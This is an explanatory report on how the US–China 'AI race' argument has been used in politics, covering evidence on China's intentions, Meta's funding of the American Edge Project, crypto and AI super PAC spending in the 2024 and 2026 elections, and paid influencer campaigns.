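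His target is narrower than rivalry in general. He means the claim that China is sprinting to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, so that it can dominate the world permanently. Transformer's article, which draws on research he co-wrote, offers several kinds of evidence against it:

- China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on putting AI to use across the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 commits the country only to "explore development paths" for general AI.
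- The government hasn't moved to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would probably require.
- Chinese companies that say they are pursuing AGI have far less money. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The lack of money and pooled computing power is stronger evidence than the wording of published plans, since a government with a secret project wouldn't announce it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research. They conclude, more cautiously than Ó hÉigeartaigh, that it is "far from clear" that the two countries are racing. They worry that China may start racing if it hears often enough that it already is.

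Abiri accepts that the United States and China are competing and asks whether abandoning safety rules would help either of them. He calls that policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and the result "mutually assured deregulation", after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Each government drops safeguards for fear that the other will get ahead, and both end up more exposed to cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and, eventually, AI that nobody controls. His conclusion depends on those dangers crossing borders, because if deregulation caused only local harm, neither country would have reason to care about the other's rules.

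Abiri finds a logic in Beijing similar to Washington's, but Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees. China's 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have required companies to obtain licences. The final version dropped this requirement but kept security assessments and required companies to file details of their algorithms, at a time when the United States had no comparable federal law. Schmidt's 2021 remark that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation" therefore looks wrong, or at least out of date.

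### The case that the rivalry is real

China's leaders, and not only American lobbyists, have described AI as a contest between nations. In October 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. Gao Wen, a prominent Chinese computer scientist, called AI the "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the Communist Party's newspaper. The government has also announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics. Amadori and colleagues cite reports that it warned AI leaders against travelling to the United States.

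A country whose rival might use AI to find submarines or break into networks has reason to worry, even if that rival has no plan to build AGI. China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in 2023 that AI might bring "major changes in the way of warfare". China's armed forces have reportedly used chatbots from the company Baidu to train military AI, though Baidu denies any connection with the project.

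Chinese models also remain close to American ones. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are Chinese, and they trail the strongest American models by some months. Jin and colleagues cite DeepSeek's models and, more recently, Moonshot's Kimi K3 as examples of their growing prominence. American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap may be wider than public comparisons suggest.

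Four years of chip controls haven't pushed China out of the competition. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that need less computing power after October 2022, and that Chinese developers became much more active in open projects around the time of major US policy announcements. The controls may have caused these changes, but DeepSeek's success and general excitement about AI could also have contributed.

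A small gap between American and Chinese AI shows that China can compete, but not that its government wants to dominate the world through AI. An American general planning for 2030 has to consider what Chinese systems will be able to do, whatever Beijing intends today. Beijing's intentions matter much more to someone deciding whether to skip safety tests, because an agreement to slow down is possible only if the other side isn't determined to win at any cost.

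American officials also seem to have believed what they were saying. Axios reported in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with President Biden's senior advisers "came back to China". Officials who speak to reporters anonymously still want to make an impression, so this is weaker evidence than an internal memo. But these officials were about to leave office and had imposed controls that American chip companies disliked.

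### What was already in place

By the end of 2022, Congress had received its own commission's warning about China, the Pentagon had begun asking for more money for AI, and the administration had imposed the chip controls. Leading the Future didn't exist until August 2025, so its spending can't have created the belief that the United States is in an AI race or the two parties' agreement that the country must not lose it.

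Zuckerberg used China as an argument against regulation in 2018, and Schmidt did so in 2021, well before the recent campaigns. Under Biden, however, the race argument mainly supported chip controls, and the government also had an executive order on AI safety. Putting the race ahead of safety rules became White House policy only in January 2025, seven months before Leading the Future began.

By then, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had also each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as had Altman personally. Several of Trump's AI appointees, including a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, came from the same circle of investors and companies. These ties could have influenced the new policy, but Trump may also have appointed people who already agreed with him.

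The later campaigns could still have spread the argument to more voters and applied it to particular bills, such as state AI laws. To measure their effect, researchers would have to use as a baseline the level of alarm about China in early 2025, when both parties were already treating DeepSeek's model as a national challenge.

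## Facebook's American Edge Project and the China argument

In August 2021, four years before Leading the Future began, the American Edge Project ran a national television ad against "overreaching bills" that it said would "strengthen our adversaries". The ad showed the flags of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. The bills were antitrust measures meant to limit the power of the largest online platforms, including Facebook, which was funding American Edge. By 2024 the group was using much the same argument against AI regulation.

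### The donor

American Edge is a 501(c)(4), so it doesn't have to name its donors publicly. It incorporated in December 2019, and in May 2020 a Facebook spokesperson told the Washington Post that the company was "contributing to" it. A month later, ten organisations asked Mark Zuckerberg to shut the group down because it would keep its backers secret, according to Public Citizen's *Groups to Facebook*. Facebook could already make its case openly. The organisations noted in their letter that it had spent $16.7 million on lobbying in 2019 (Public Citizen, 2020).

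The amount Facebook had given became public much later. The group's first tax return listed a single donation of $4 million, without naming the donor. In May 2022, the Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* inferred from that donation and the spokesperson's statement that Facebook was the only funder.

By then the group had received much larger sums. Grantable's *American Edge* compiles the figures from the group's tax returns, each filed more than ten months after the end of the year it covered.

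| Year to 31 October | Income | Spending | Date the return arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.0 million | $2.7 million | September 2021 |
| 2021 | $34.0 million | $21.6 million | September 2022 |
| 2022 | $47.5 million | $46.8 million | September 2023 |
| 2023 | $31.9 million | $30.4 million | September 2024 |
| 2024 | $24.1 million | $34.0 million | September 2025 |
| 2025 | $26.1 million | $28.2 million | September 2026 |

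Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, gave $38 million in the first two of these years, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*, which cites tax records and reporting by CNBC. CNBC published its report in May 2023, nearly three and a half years after American Edge began and several months after the antitrust bills died.

The evidence that Meta paid American Edge is good for those two years and much weaker afterwards. American Edge has taken in about $168 million in total, and the source of roughly $130 million of it isn't public. Meta may well have given most of that too, but the returns don't show whether it did.

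### How American Edge made its case

American Edge recruited former officials from both parties. Two former senators, the Republican Saxby Chambliss and the Democrat Kent Conrad, led its economic advisory board. Another Republican and another Democrat led a board on internet access. The first leaders of the national security board were Frances Townsend, George W. Bush's former homeland security adviser, and James Stavridis, a retired admiral and former NATO commander. Stavridis seems to have left in the summer of 2021.

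These advisers wrote opinion pieces for the group. Readers who trusted a retired admiral's warning about Chinese technology had reason to want to know that Facebook funded the group, though nothing in the record suggests that Stavridis or Townsend changed their views for American Edge.

The group also gave money to members of its coalition of 24 organisations. In its first year it made eight grants of between $7,500 and $25,000, totalling $100,000. The largest went to the Lexington Institute, a conservative think tank, which published a 21-page report arguing that national security depends on a strong technology industry. The institute disclosed the funding on the last page, though it named American Edge and not Facebook.

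Other recipients included business associations. The National Black Chamber of Commerce received $10,000, and its president wrote two articles during Black History Month on how technology platforms help Black-owned businesses. Facebook had funded the chamber directly from 2015 to 2019. The chamber disappeared from Facebook's published list of recipients in 2020, the year American Edge's grant appeared. The Financial Services Innovation Coalition, which campaigns for poorer communities, received $7,500 and later asked Congress not to vote on four antitrust bills "without serious changes".

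The Tech Transparency Project found that at least 12 of the 24 members had received money from American Edge or directly from Facebook. Many of them probably opposed regulation already. That explanation fits the Trade Alliance to Promote Prosperity less well, because it mostly posted about healthcare costs and drug prices. It received $10,000 and regularly promoted American Edge's material. Around 30 September 2020, it and three other grant recipients tweeted the same American Edge ad with the same hashtag. This is good evidence that American Edge coordinated its allies' messages, but not that the grants changed their opinions.

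The argument also appeared in local newspapers under the names of apparently independent writers. Karen Kerrigan, whose Small Business and Entrepreneurship Council had received $15,000 from American Edge, wrote in California's OC Register that small businesses would be "collateral damage" of the Senate's antitrust bill. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that American Edge had also paid to place opinion pieces in local papers around the country, signed by representatives of local business groups.

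American Edge then commissioned polls suggesting that the public agreed with it, paying the research company Ipsos for five between October 2020 and September 2021. In one, 85 percent of voters agreed that technology companies make products that improve people's lives, and 81 percent thought it dangerous for the United States to fall behind in technology. Neither result is much evidence of what voters thought about antitrust, because someone could agree with both statements and still want to stop Amazon from promoting its own products over other sellers'. In a 2021 poll by Vox and Data for Progress, 59 percent of respondents supported breaking up the big technology companies.

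The polls were still useful in Washington. On 28 October 2021 American Edge sponsored Axios PM, an evening newsletter, with the headline "There's virtually no constituency for anti-competitive legislation", as quoted in Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Investigation* (2022). That week it also sponsored Politico's Morning Tech, which Politico's marketing department said reached 82 percent of Senate offices. Oil companies had bought space in Politico's newsletters to reach the same audience. A congressional aide who saw American Edge named as the sponsor wouldn't have learned from the name that Facebook was paying.

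Tech Transparency Project estimated the cost of these placements from the newsletters' weekly rates and took television figures from the tracking company iSpot.tv:

- $935,000 for sponsoring Axios, Politico and Punchbowl newsletters between February and October 2021
- nearly $3 million for television ads in 2021, including about $1 million for the August ad with the four flags
- $786,508 for Facebook ads from August 2020 to December 2021, so some of Facebook's donation came back to it as revenue
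- at least $68,600 for YouTube ads, and perhaps another $325,000 for videos that the group hadn't labelled as political

The watchdog put the total at more than $5.4 million. American Edge spent $21.6 million in the year to October 2021 alone, so even a careful outside count probably missed most of the campaign. Not all of the spending was advertising, but grants have made up less than 1 percent of it since the group began. Intellispect, which also compiles nonprofits' tax returns, lists $28.8 million for miscellaneous outside services in the year to October 2023, out of $30.4 million in total. The main contractors worked on strategy, surveys, media and field programmes. American Edge reported no lobbying fees.

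### China and the antitrust bills

American Edge's first ad, in August 2020, showed technology keeping people connected during the pandemic and didn't mention China or any policy. The tone changed when the House Judiciary Committee took up six antitrust bills in June 2021. That month the group published a list of five ways the bills would allow China "to win over the United States".

The Connected Commerce Council, a member of the American Edge Project, ran Facebook ads with the question "Should Washington adopt Chinese-style economic policies?" People who clicked "No" reached a petition against the antitrust bills.

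A serious version of this argument is that large technology companies pay for a great deal of research, some of it useful to the military, so a law that badly damaged them could weaken the country. But American Edge would have needed to show that the bills would do that much damage. The main Senate bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped large platforms from favouring their own products over competitors'. A companion bill would have stopped Apple and Google from making app developers use their payment systems, according to S&P Global (2022). Both bills would have cost the platforms money, but many of the businesses that stood to gain were also American.

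Meanwhile, Facebook ran ads under its own name that welcomed new internet regulations on privacy, elections and moving personal data between services, but did not mention antitrust. The separate campaigns let Facebook appear cooperative while American Edge made the harsher argument, although a company can consistently support some rules and oppose others.

### Why the Senate never voted

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the main bill in January 2022 with support from both parties. In May the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, promised a vote by early summer. The Senate never held that vote, and the bill expired when the Congress ended.

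Critics blamed lobbying for the bill's failure. Common Dreams (2022) cited a Public Citizen report that opponents had spent nearly $277 million on lobbying, compared with about $45 million by supporters. The $277 million covers everything these opponents lobbied on, and much of it may have been unrelated to the bill. The American Prospect (2023) accused Schumer of siding with the industry and delaying until time ran out, even though lawmakers generally believed the bill had enough votes to pass.

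Amy Klobuchar, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, gave a different reason that summer, saying her party had put the Inflation Reduction Act, a large tax and spending bill, first (The Washington Times, 2022). That plausibly explains the missed summer vote, though Klobuchar still needed Schumer's cooperation and had reason not to blame him. It explains the rest of the year less well. The Inflation Reduction Act became law in August, and in December Chuck Grassley, a senior Republican, was still urging Schumer to hold a vote. Congressional leaders also left the bill out of the year-end spending package, Hemmadi (2022) reported in *U.S. Big Tech antitrust bills fail to make Congressional final cut*.

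Opponents said the bill lacked support. Most Senate bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the industry campaign Don't Break What Works (2022) said the sponsors never had 60. The campaign was not neutral, but a majority leader with little time left has reason to avoid a bill that might fail. Lobbying could also have kept the count below 60, so the three explanations may all be partly right. There was no recorded vote, so nobody can check who would have supported the bill.

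American Edge's contribution is even harder to isolate. It spent $46.8 million in the year to October 2022, the most in its history, while the Senate bill was pending. But its ads don't seem to have turned the public against the bill. The American Prospect cites a poll from the summer of 2022 in which 76 percent supported it, with similar results in the states with the closest elections. Support might have been higher without the ads, and the poll result may have depended on how the pollster described the bill.

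If the campaign mattered, it more likely worked by worrying legislators. The newsletter item about "virtually no constituency" told them that voters wouldn't reward them for supporting antitrust, and the group aimed some Facebook ads at the constituents of particular members. There was no roll call, so researchers can't compare the votes of members whose districts saw many of these ads with those of similar members whose districts saw few. In explaining why the bill failed, Don't Break What Works also listed national security first among the concerns. The industry evidently thought the argument was worth making, but nobody has identified a senator who changed position because of it.

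### The move to AI

Between February and June 2024, American Edge spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads about AI. Transformer analysed the ads using Meta's public library of political ads and found that they repeatedly claimed that AI regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States. One ad described AI regulation as "pro-China legislation". Between 6 and 7.5 million people saw the ads, at a cost of about two and a half cents per person.

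Many of the ads asked people to send their representatives a ready-made letter about "anti-innovation legislation". The letter warned that China was increasing its lead in AI patent filings, a weak measure of who has the better technology because it counts applications regardless of quality. The ads didn't name the legislation, so readers couldn't look up a bill and judge whether it would hurt small businesses or help China.

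By this time, Meta had a direct interest in AI regulation. It was developing Llama, a family of AI models that anyone could download. Its head of government affairs, Nick Clegg, was warning governments that regulation could stifle innovation, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had signed a letter criticising President Biden's executive order on AI.

Meta didn't reply to Transformer's request for comment. American Edge's chief executive, Doug Kelly, said China had a $1.4 trillion plan to replace the United States as the world's technology leader, and that losing the lead would endanger national security. "It matters greatly which country builds the future," he said. Many people with no connection to Meta share that concern, and Chinese leaders' statements support part of it. But in his statement, Kelly defended the message without addressing who was paying for it.

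In late 2024 American Edge took up an issue closer to Meta's own business. It published a report that called China's open-source AI a "Trojan horse" for the Communist Party's values and urged Washington to avoid "unilateral restrictions" on exporting American AI systems. A company can't easily keep a freely downloadable model out of China, so such restrictions could have affected Meta's Llama more than models that run only on their developers' servers. Fox News covered the report and described American Edge as a "pro-tech advocacy group", without mentioning Meta. American Edge's concern about Chinese open models was reasonable, but readers needed to know about Meta's past funding to judge why the group preferred this remedy.

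American Edge kept up its spending, which came to $28.2 million in the year to October 2025. That year it made 14 grants totalling $160,000, mostly to organisations it had funded the year before. They included the Latino Coalition, the Hispanic Heritage Foundation and the National Puerto Rican Chamber of Commerce. All the grants were for general support, so the tax records don't show whether recipients did anything about AI in return.

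Meta has also begun to spend more openly. In September 2025 it launched a super PAC to support state candidates friendly to the technology industry, according to CIO Dive. American Edge still discloses its finances slowly. If it keeps to its usual schedule, it will file its tax return for the year to October 2026 in September 2027.

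## Crypto's election model and the AI super PACs

Super PACs must name their donors, so the money behind the cryptocurrency industry's campaign in the 2024 elections was much easier to trace than American Edge's. Most of it came from a few companies and went through a super PAC called Fairshake. Within about a week in spring 2024, the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each gave Fairshake $25 million, as Rowe (2024) reported in Fortune. The next year, Andreessen Horowitz helped start a similar network for AI.

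### Fairshake in 2024

By the end of January 2024, Fairshake and its affiliates already had more than $85 million to spend. According to Fortune (2024), that was more than the super PACs of the National Rifle Association and the gun-control group Everytown had raised combined. Fairshake went on to raise about $170 million, according to a CNBC report republished by Newsio (2024). Figures for its spending range from about $135 million, in Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*, to nearly $200 million, on the legal site LPE Project.

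Fairshake worked through two affiliates, Defend American Jobs for Republican candidates and Protect Progress for Democrats, and their ads rarely mentioned crypto. In Nevada, Fairshake spent nearly $2 million on Steven Horsford, a Democratic congressman who had voted for crypto bills. One ad praised him for capping insulin prices and bringing union jobs to the state. Axios' *No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* (2024) lists similar cases. Ads for Elissa Slotkin in Michigan were about securing the border, and those for Ruben Gallego in Arizona were about his military service.

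The Horsford ad ended by naming Fairshake as the group responsible, as the law requires, but did not state the group's purpose. Viewers could look up Fairshake's donors, though nothing in the ad gave them a reason to.

A person familiar with Fairshake's approach told the New Yorker that the message to politicians was "If you are anti we will tear you apart." According to Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024), a former Coinbase employee told the magazine that the aim was to hit politicians "where they are most sensitive" rather than to explain crypto.

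Fairshake carried out the threat early in the year against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. White found that it spent roughly $10 million opposing her, mostly on attack ads that didn't mention cryptocurrency. Porter lost the primary eight months before the general election, which gave other candidates time to consider Fairshake's spending against her.

The largest target was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Crypto groups spent about $40 million supporting his opponent, Bernie Moreno. According to The Washington Times (2024), the pro-Moreno ads mentioned neither crypto nor Brown. Brown lost, and Fairshake announced that he was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts".

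### How much the money explains

Brown faced a difficult race anyway. Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points, while Brown lost by less than four. Fairshake's claim to have won 91 percent of its races is also weak evidence of its influence, because crypto groups mostly picked likely winners. Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase, endorsed 39 candidates that year, and forecasters gave 27 of them at least a 90 percent chance of winning.

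Congress then passed a law the industry wanted, the GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The Senate had passed it 68 to 30, and the seats that Fairshake helped to win were not decisive. Fairshake's network spent most heavily on the Senate races in Ohio, Arizona and Michigan. If opponents of the bill had won all three, at least 65 senators would still have supported it, five more than it takes to end debate.

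Fairshake's effect on everyone else is harder to rule out. A senator who watched what happened to Porter may have decided that crypto wasn't worth a fight. But Congress was already moving in the industry's direction. In May 2024, both houses voted to overturn guidance that discouraged banks from holding crypto for customers, and President Biden vetoed the measure. Fairshake's $85 million was public by then, so fear might explain some of those votes too. To separate fear from agreement, researchers would need to know what legislators thought of crypto before Fairshake existed. The new president also supported the industry, and his willingness to sign its legislation didn't depend on Fairshake's ads.

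### The same people and the same design

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, was also Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist. The other, Zac Moffatt, runs Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Chris Lehane, who had directed much of Coinbase's political work, was by then head of global affairs at OpenAI and took part in early conversations about promoting industry-friendly AI policy, according to the Wall Street Journal, which Transformer cites.

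Like Fairshake, the network has one super PAC for each party's candidates. It also made the same kind of threat, promising to support candidates who agreed with its agenda and oppose those who didn't.

In their launch statement, the organisers said they would oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, warned that without the right policies the country risked "ceding the future of AI". This was open advocacy, since McCune was speaking for a company that had announced its role.

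Crypto companies supplied the method, but the filings contain little evidence that they are also paying for race framing. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page of White's campaign-finance tracker, lists individual gifts almost entirely from Andreessen Horowitz's two founders and from Greg and Anna Brockman. Neither Coinbase nor Ripple is among the main donors. The financial connection is Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in both industries and paid for both networks. The tracker also shows $23.8 million from AI-linked donors to Fairshake, so the records contain more evidence of AI investors paying for crypto's campaign than of crypto companies paying for AI's.

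Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, funds the other side of the AI argument through You Can Push Back, a super PAC that focuses on AI and has supported candidates who favour regulating it. Ripple was one of Fairshake's biggest donors.

Build American AI doesn't publish its donors, so the filings don't show who paid for its messages about China. A crypto company could have paid for them without outsiders knowing, but there is no evidence that one did.

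### Leading the Future's money

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation based on FEC filings, reports that Leading the Future had received $125 million by the autumn of 2026. White's tracker shows only $75.1 million for the same committee and may be missing later gifts. The organisers said in April that the whole network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Outsiders can't check that total because it includes affiliated groups.

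Leading the Future buys few ads itself. Of the roughly $52 million it had paid out, $20 million went to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which targets Republicans. It gave another $3 million to a Florida committee, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026). In October it added Building the Future, for candidates who support data centres.

A voter who sees a Think Big ad can trace the money to the Brockmans in two steps, but finding out who made the ad is much harder. By spring 2026, Think Big had paid 96.8 percent of its spending, over $6.4 million, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid 94.4 percent, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were new. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), they were registered in Delaware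 on the same day, and both gave mail centres as their addresses.

The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC on 5 May 2026. It argues that companies with no visible staff or history can't have supplied everything the super PACs reported buying, and must have passed the money to established firms. Federal law requires committees to disclose those firms if the company in between is only a shell. In the Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Saurav Ghosh suggests that the firms may not have wanted the public to connect them with opposition to AI rules, and that consultants who normally serve one party may not have wanted politicians to know they were working for a network that funds both.

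These are allegations, and the FEC lacked the quorum to investigate them before December. If both super PACs kept paying the same shares, more than $30 million of the $35 million they had spent by the end of the campaign went through the two companies. The arrangement hides contractors rather than donors, so it matters less for judging an ad's motive, but it keeps reporters from asking those contractors what instructions they received.

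### Public First Action's money

Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action. Unlike its rival Leading the Future, which is a super PAC with a 501(c)(4) attached, Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that funds super PACs, and this difference greatly affects what the public can see.

| Super PAC | Candidates it supports | Money from its parent | Must the parent name its donors? |
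|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Democrats | $20 million | Yes |
| American Mission | Republicans | $20 million | Yes |
| Jobs and Democracy | Democrats | $15.4 million | Generally no |
| Defending Our Values | Republicans | $7.9 million | Generally no |
| Public First | Both | $1 million | Generally no |

The FEC's records for Jobs and Democracy mostly list Public First Action. That group's biggest known donor, Anthropic, chose to announce its gifts of $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. At the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that only the first $20 million had come from Anthropic by then. At least $60 million therefore came from other donors, most of whom the public can't identify.

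Anthropic says its money can't be used to elect anyone. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced that both gifts were exclusively for public education and policy work, a limit it hadn't mentioned in its February announcement. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) and Bloomberg both described the first gift as money to back candidates.

A restriction like this can be genuine and still have little effect on elections, because money is interchangeable. A group with $20 million of its own might plan to spend half on education and half on campaigns. If a donor then gives it $20 million for education alone, the group can pay for all its education work from the gift and put its own $20 million into campaigns, doubling its election spending without breaking the condition. It isn't publicly known whether Public First Action did anything like this.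 It had enough money from other donors to cover the $24.3 million it gave its super PACs.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which can spend it on elections. The FEC disclosed the gift in July, two months after he made it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

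Anthropic also uses race framing, and explained its first gift partly as a way to "keep America ahead in the AI race" (Anthropic, 2026). Like Leading the Future's backers, it has money at stake, but it uses the contest with China to argue for both safety rules and chip restrictions. A listener therefore can't infer from race framing alone which policy a speaker is being paid to support.

Meta has stayed out of both networks and announced that it was funding two super PACs of its own. They are the American Technology Excellence Project, which it launched in September 2025 for state candidates, and a separate one for California.

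### Ads that leave out AI

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns for Bellingcat and found that both networks often left out AI and adjusted their politics to the audience. Leading the Future paid for Think Big ads in Utah that praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", and for American Mission ads in Texas that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's super PACs supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred in Texas with ads that took opposite attitudes to Trump and didn't mention AI.

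American Mission had spent about $747,000 supporting Gober by late February, nearly half of all the advertising in his favour, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The newspaper also describes an American Mission ad that used the race argument on voters without mentioning AI, promising investment in technology to "defeat China".

Few of the election ads seem to have mentioned AI, so they probably did little to persuade voters that the country is in an AI race. They more likely served to win the gratitude of some politicians and frighten others, as Fairshake's donors had intended with their ads. Leading the Future made its argument about China mainly in press statements and through Build American AI's online campaigns.

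### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores early as its example. Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, an AI safety law that the governor signed in December 2025. He was running for Congress in New York's 12th district in Manhattan, where the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to win the seat. Moffatt and Vlasto said his legislation would limit "the entire country's ability to lead on AI jobs and innovation", as quoted in Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

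By mid-February, Think Big had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First Action's Democratic arm had responded with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated for The Intercept that the two networks had spent $21.3 million for or against him by the June primary. About $8.2 million of that was against him, which leaves some $13 million in his favour. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) gives nearly $19 million in his favour, but that figure covers three AI-focused groups.

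Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, came a close second. His supporters had outspent the group. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district will probably still send someone to Congress who favours AI rules.

Nobody can tell from one race what the ads did. The attacks may have lost Bores the few points he needed. But they also made him nationally known and helped bring in the money that supported him, and he might have finished further behind if Leading the Future had ignored him. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI rules and so isn't a neutral judge, noticed that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). "I think they know they were not responsible for it," he said.

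The campaign had mixed results as a warning. State legislators could see that writing an AI bill might bring $8 million in hostile advertising, but also that a rival network might spend more than that to defend them. Crypto sceptics could not count on such support in 2024. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won a state senate seat in June after resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill and attacking AI super PACs by name.

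Elsewhere, 25 of the first 28 candidates that Leading the Future backed won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois lost, according to an article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. Public First Action had won every race it entered except Bores's. Both records owe a good deal to which candidates the groups chose to back.

### November 2026

After the New York primary, the AI networks became cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

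Its largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the election cycle.

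Crypto groups spent more and lost more, using over $170 million of their roughly $260 million, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*. The largest share went to Ohio, where Brown was running again, this time for the seat JD Vance had left. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying to defeat him, well above what they had spent in 2024, but he won.

A Fairshake spokesman said the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, used a slightly different count and found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite. In competitive races it won 10 out of 18, and about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

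Fairshake's 92 percent win rate is weak evidence that its advertising changed results. If favourites won 97 percent of the time, competitive races were coin tosses, and advertising had no effect, a group with Fairshake's mix of races would still expect to win about 81 of 92, or 88 percent.

The same caution applies to the losses. Groups tend to spend most on struggling candidates, so heavy spending is correlated with defeat even if the ads help. It was also a bad year for Republicans, who received most of the money Leading the Future spent supporting candidates. Democrats won control of Congress, which *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes to the war with Iran, rising costs and a broader rejection of Trump's agenda. Brown's two campaigns fit that explanation well. He lost when Trump was winning Ohio comfortably and won when Trump was unpopular, despite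 the extra crypto money.

AI did matter to some voters. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats in important races. But people can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having a view on safety testing or China. If candidates' positions on AI regulation had decided the closest races, the Republicans backed by Public First Action should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. In Fortune's tally, which Stan cites, most of the Republicans in both groups lost.

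A few results did favour the supporters of regulation. In Colorado's 8th district, Public First's network spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, and Larsen's super PAC had earlier spent $977,000 to help the Democrat Manny Rutinel win his primary. White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that Rutinel won. But he was a Democrat challenging a Republican in a strong year for Democrats, so the objection to Fairshake's claims about Brown in 2024 also applies here.

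In October, before the election, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The president of his company, OpenAI, was one of the largest donors. After the election, Leading the Future still had just over $20 million, and the crypto groups had about $90 million.

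## Paid influencers and an AI-written news site

Leading the Future's super PACs ran election ads that rarely mentioned AI, but its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, paid for messages that were almost entirely about AI. In spring 2026, reporters linked the network to paid influencers, an AI-written news site and anonymous accounts on X. The influencers' instructions were about beating China. The news site and the X accounts mostly attacked people who want AI regulated, so they are relevant to the debate over safety rules but provide little evidence of how the AI race argument spreads.

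Most of the evidence comes from Taylor Lorenz, who broke the influencer story, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a campaigning watchdog that publishes Model Republic. Johnston wants tighter oversight of AI companies and believes the same political network used an anonymous account to attack him personally, so he isn't a neutral observer. But much of what he found is public, and anyone could have checked it online at the time.

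### The offer to creators

The marketing agency SM4 was recruiting influencers for Build American AI and invited Lorenz, a journalist who covers such campaigns, to take part. Her May 2026 story for WIRED, which The Tech Oversight Project reprints in part, describes offers of $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's AI progress as a threat. Several other creators told her about similar approaches. An SM4 employee said the client wanted videos about "why beating China is so important".

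The campaign began with milder messages. In early April, Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, said in an Instagram video that AI helps her stay organised and that it was important to "keep building it here in the US". Uche Madson, the Virginia influencer with 412,000 followers, talked about innovation and jobs. Neither line WIRED quotes from their videos mentions China.

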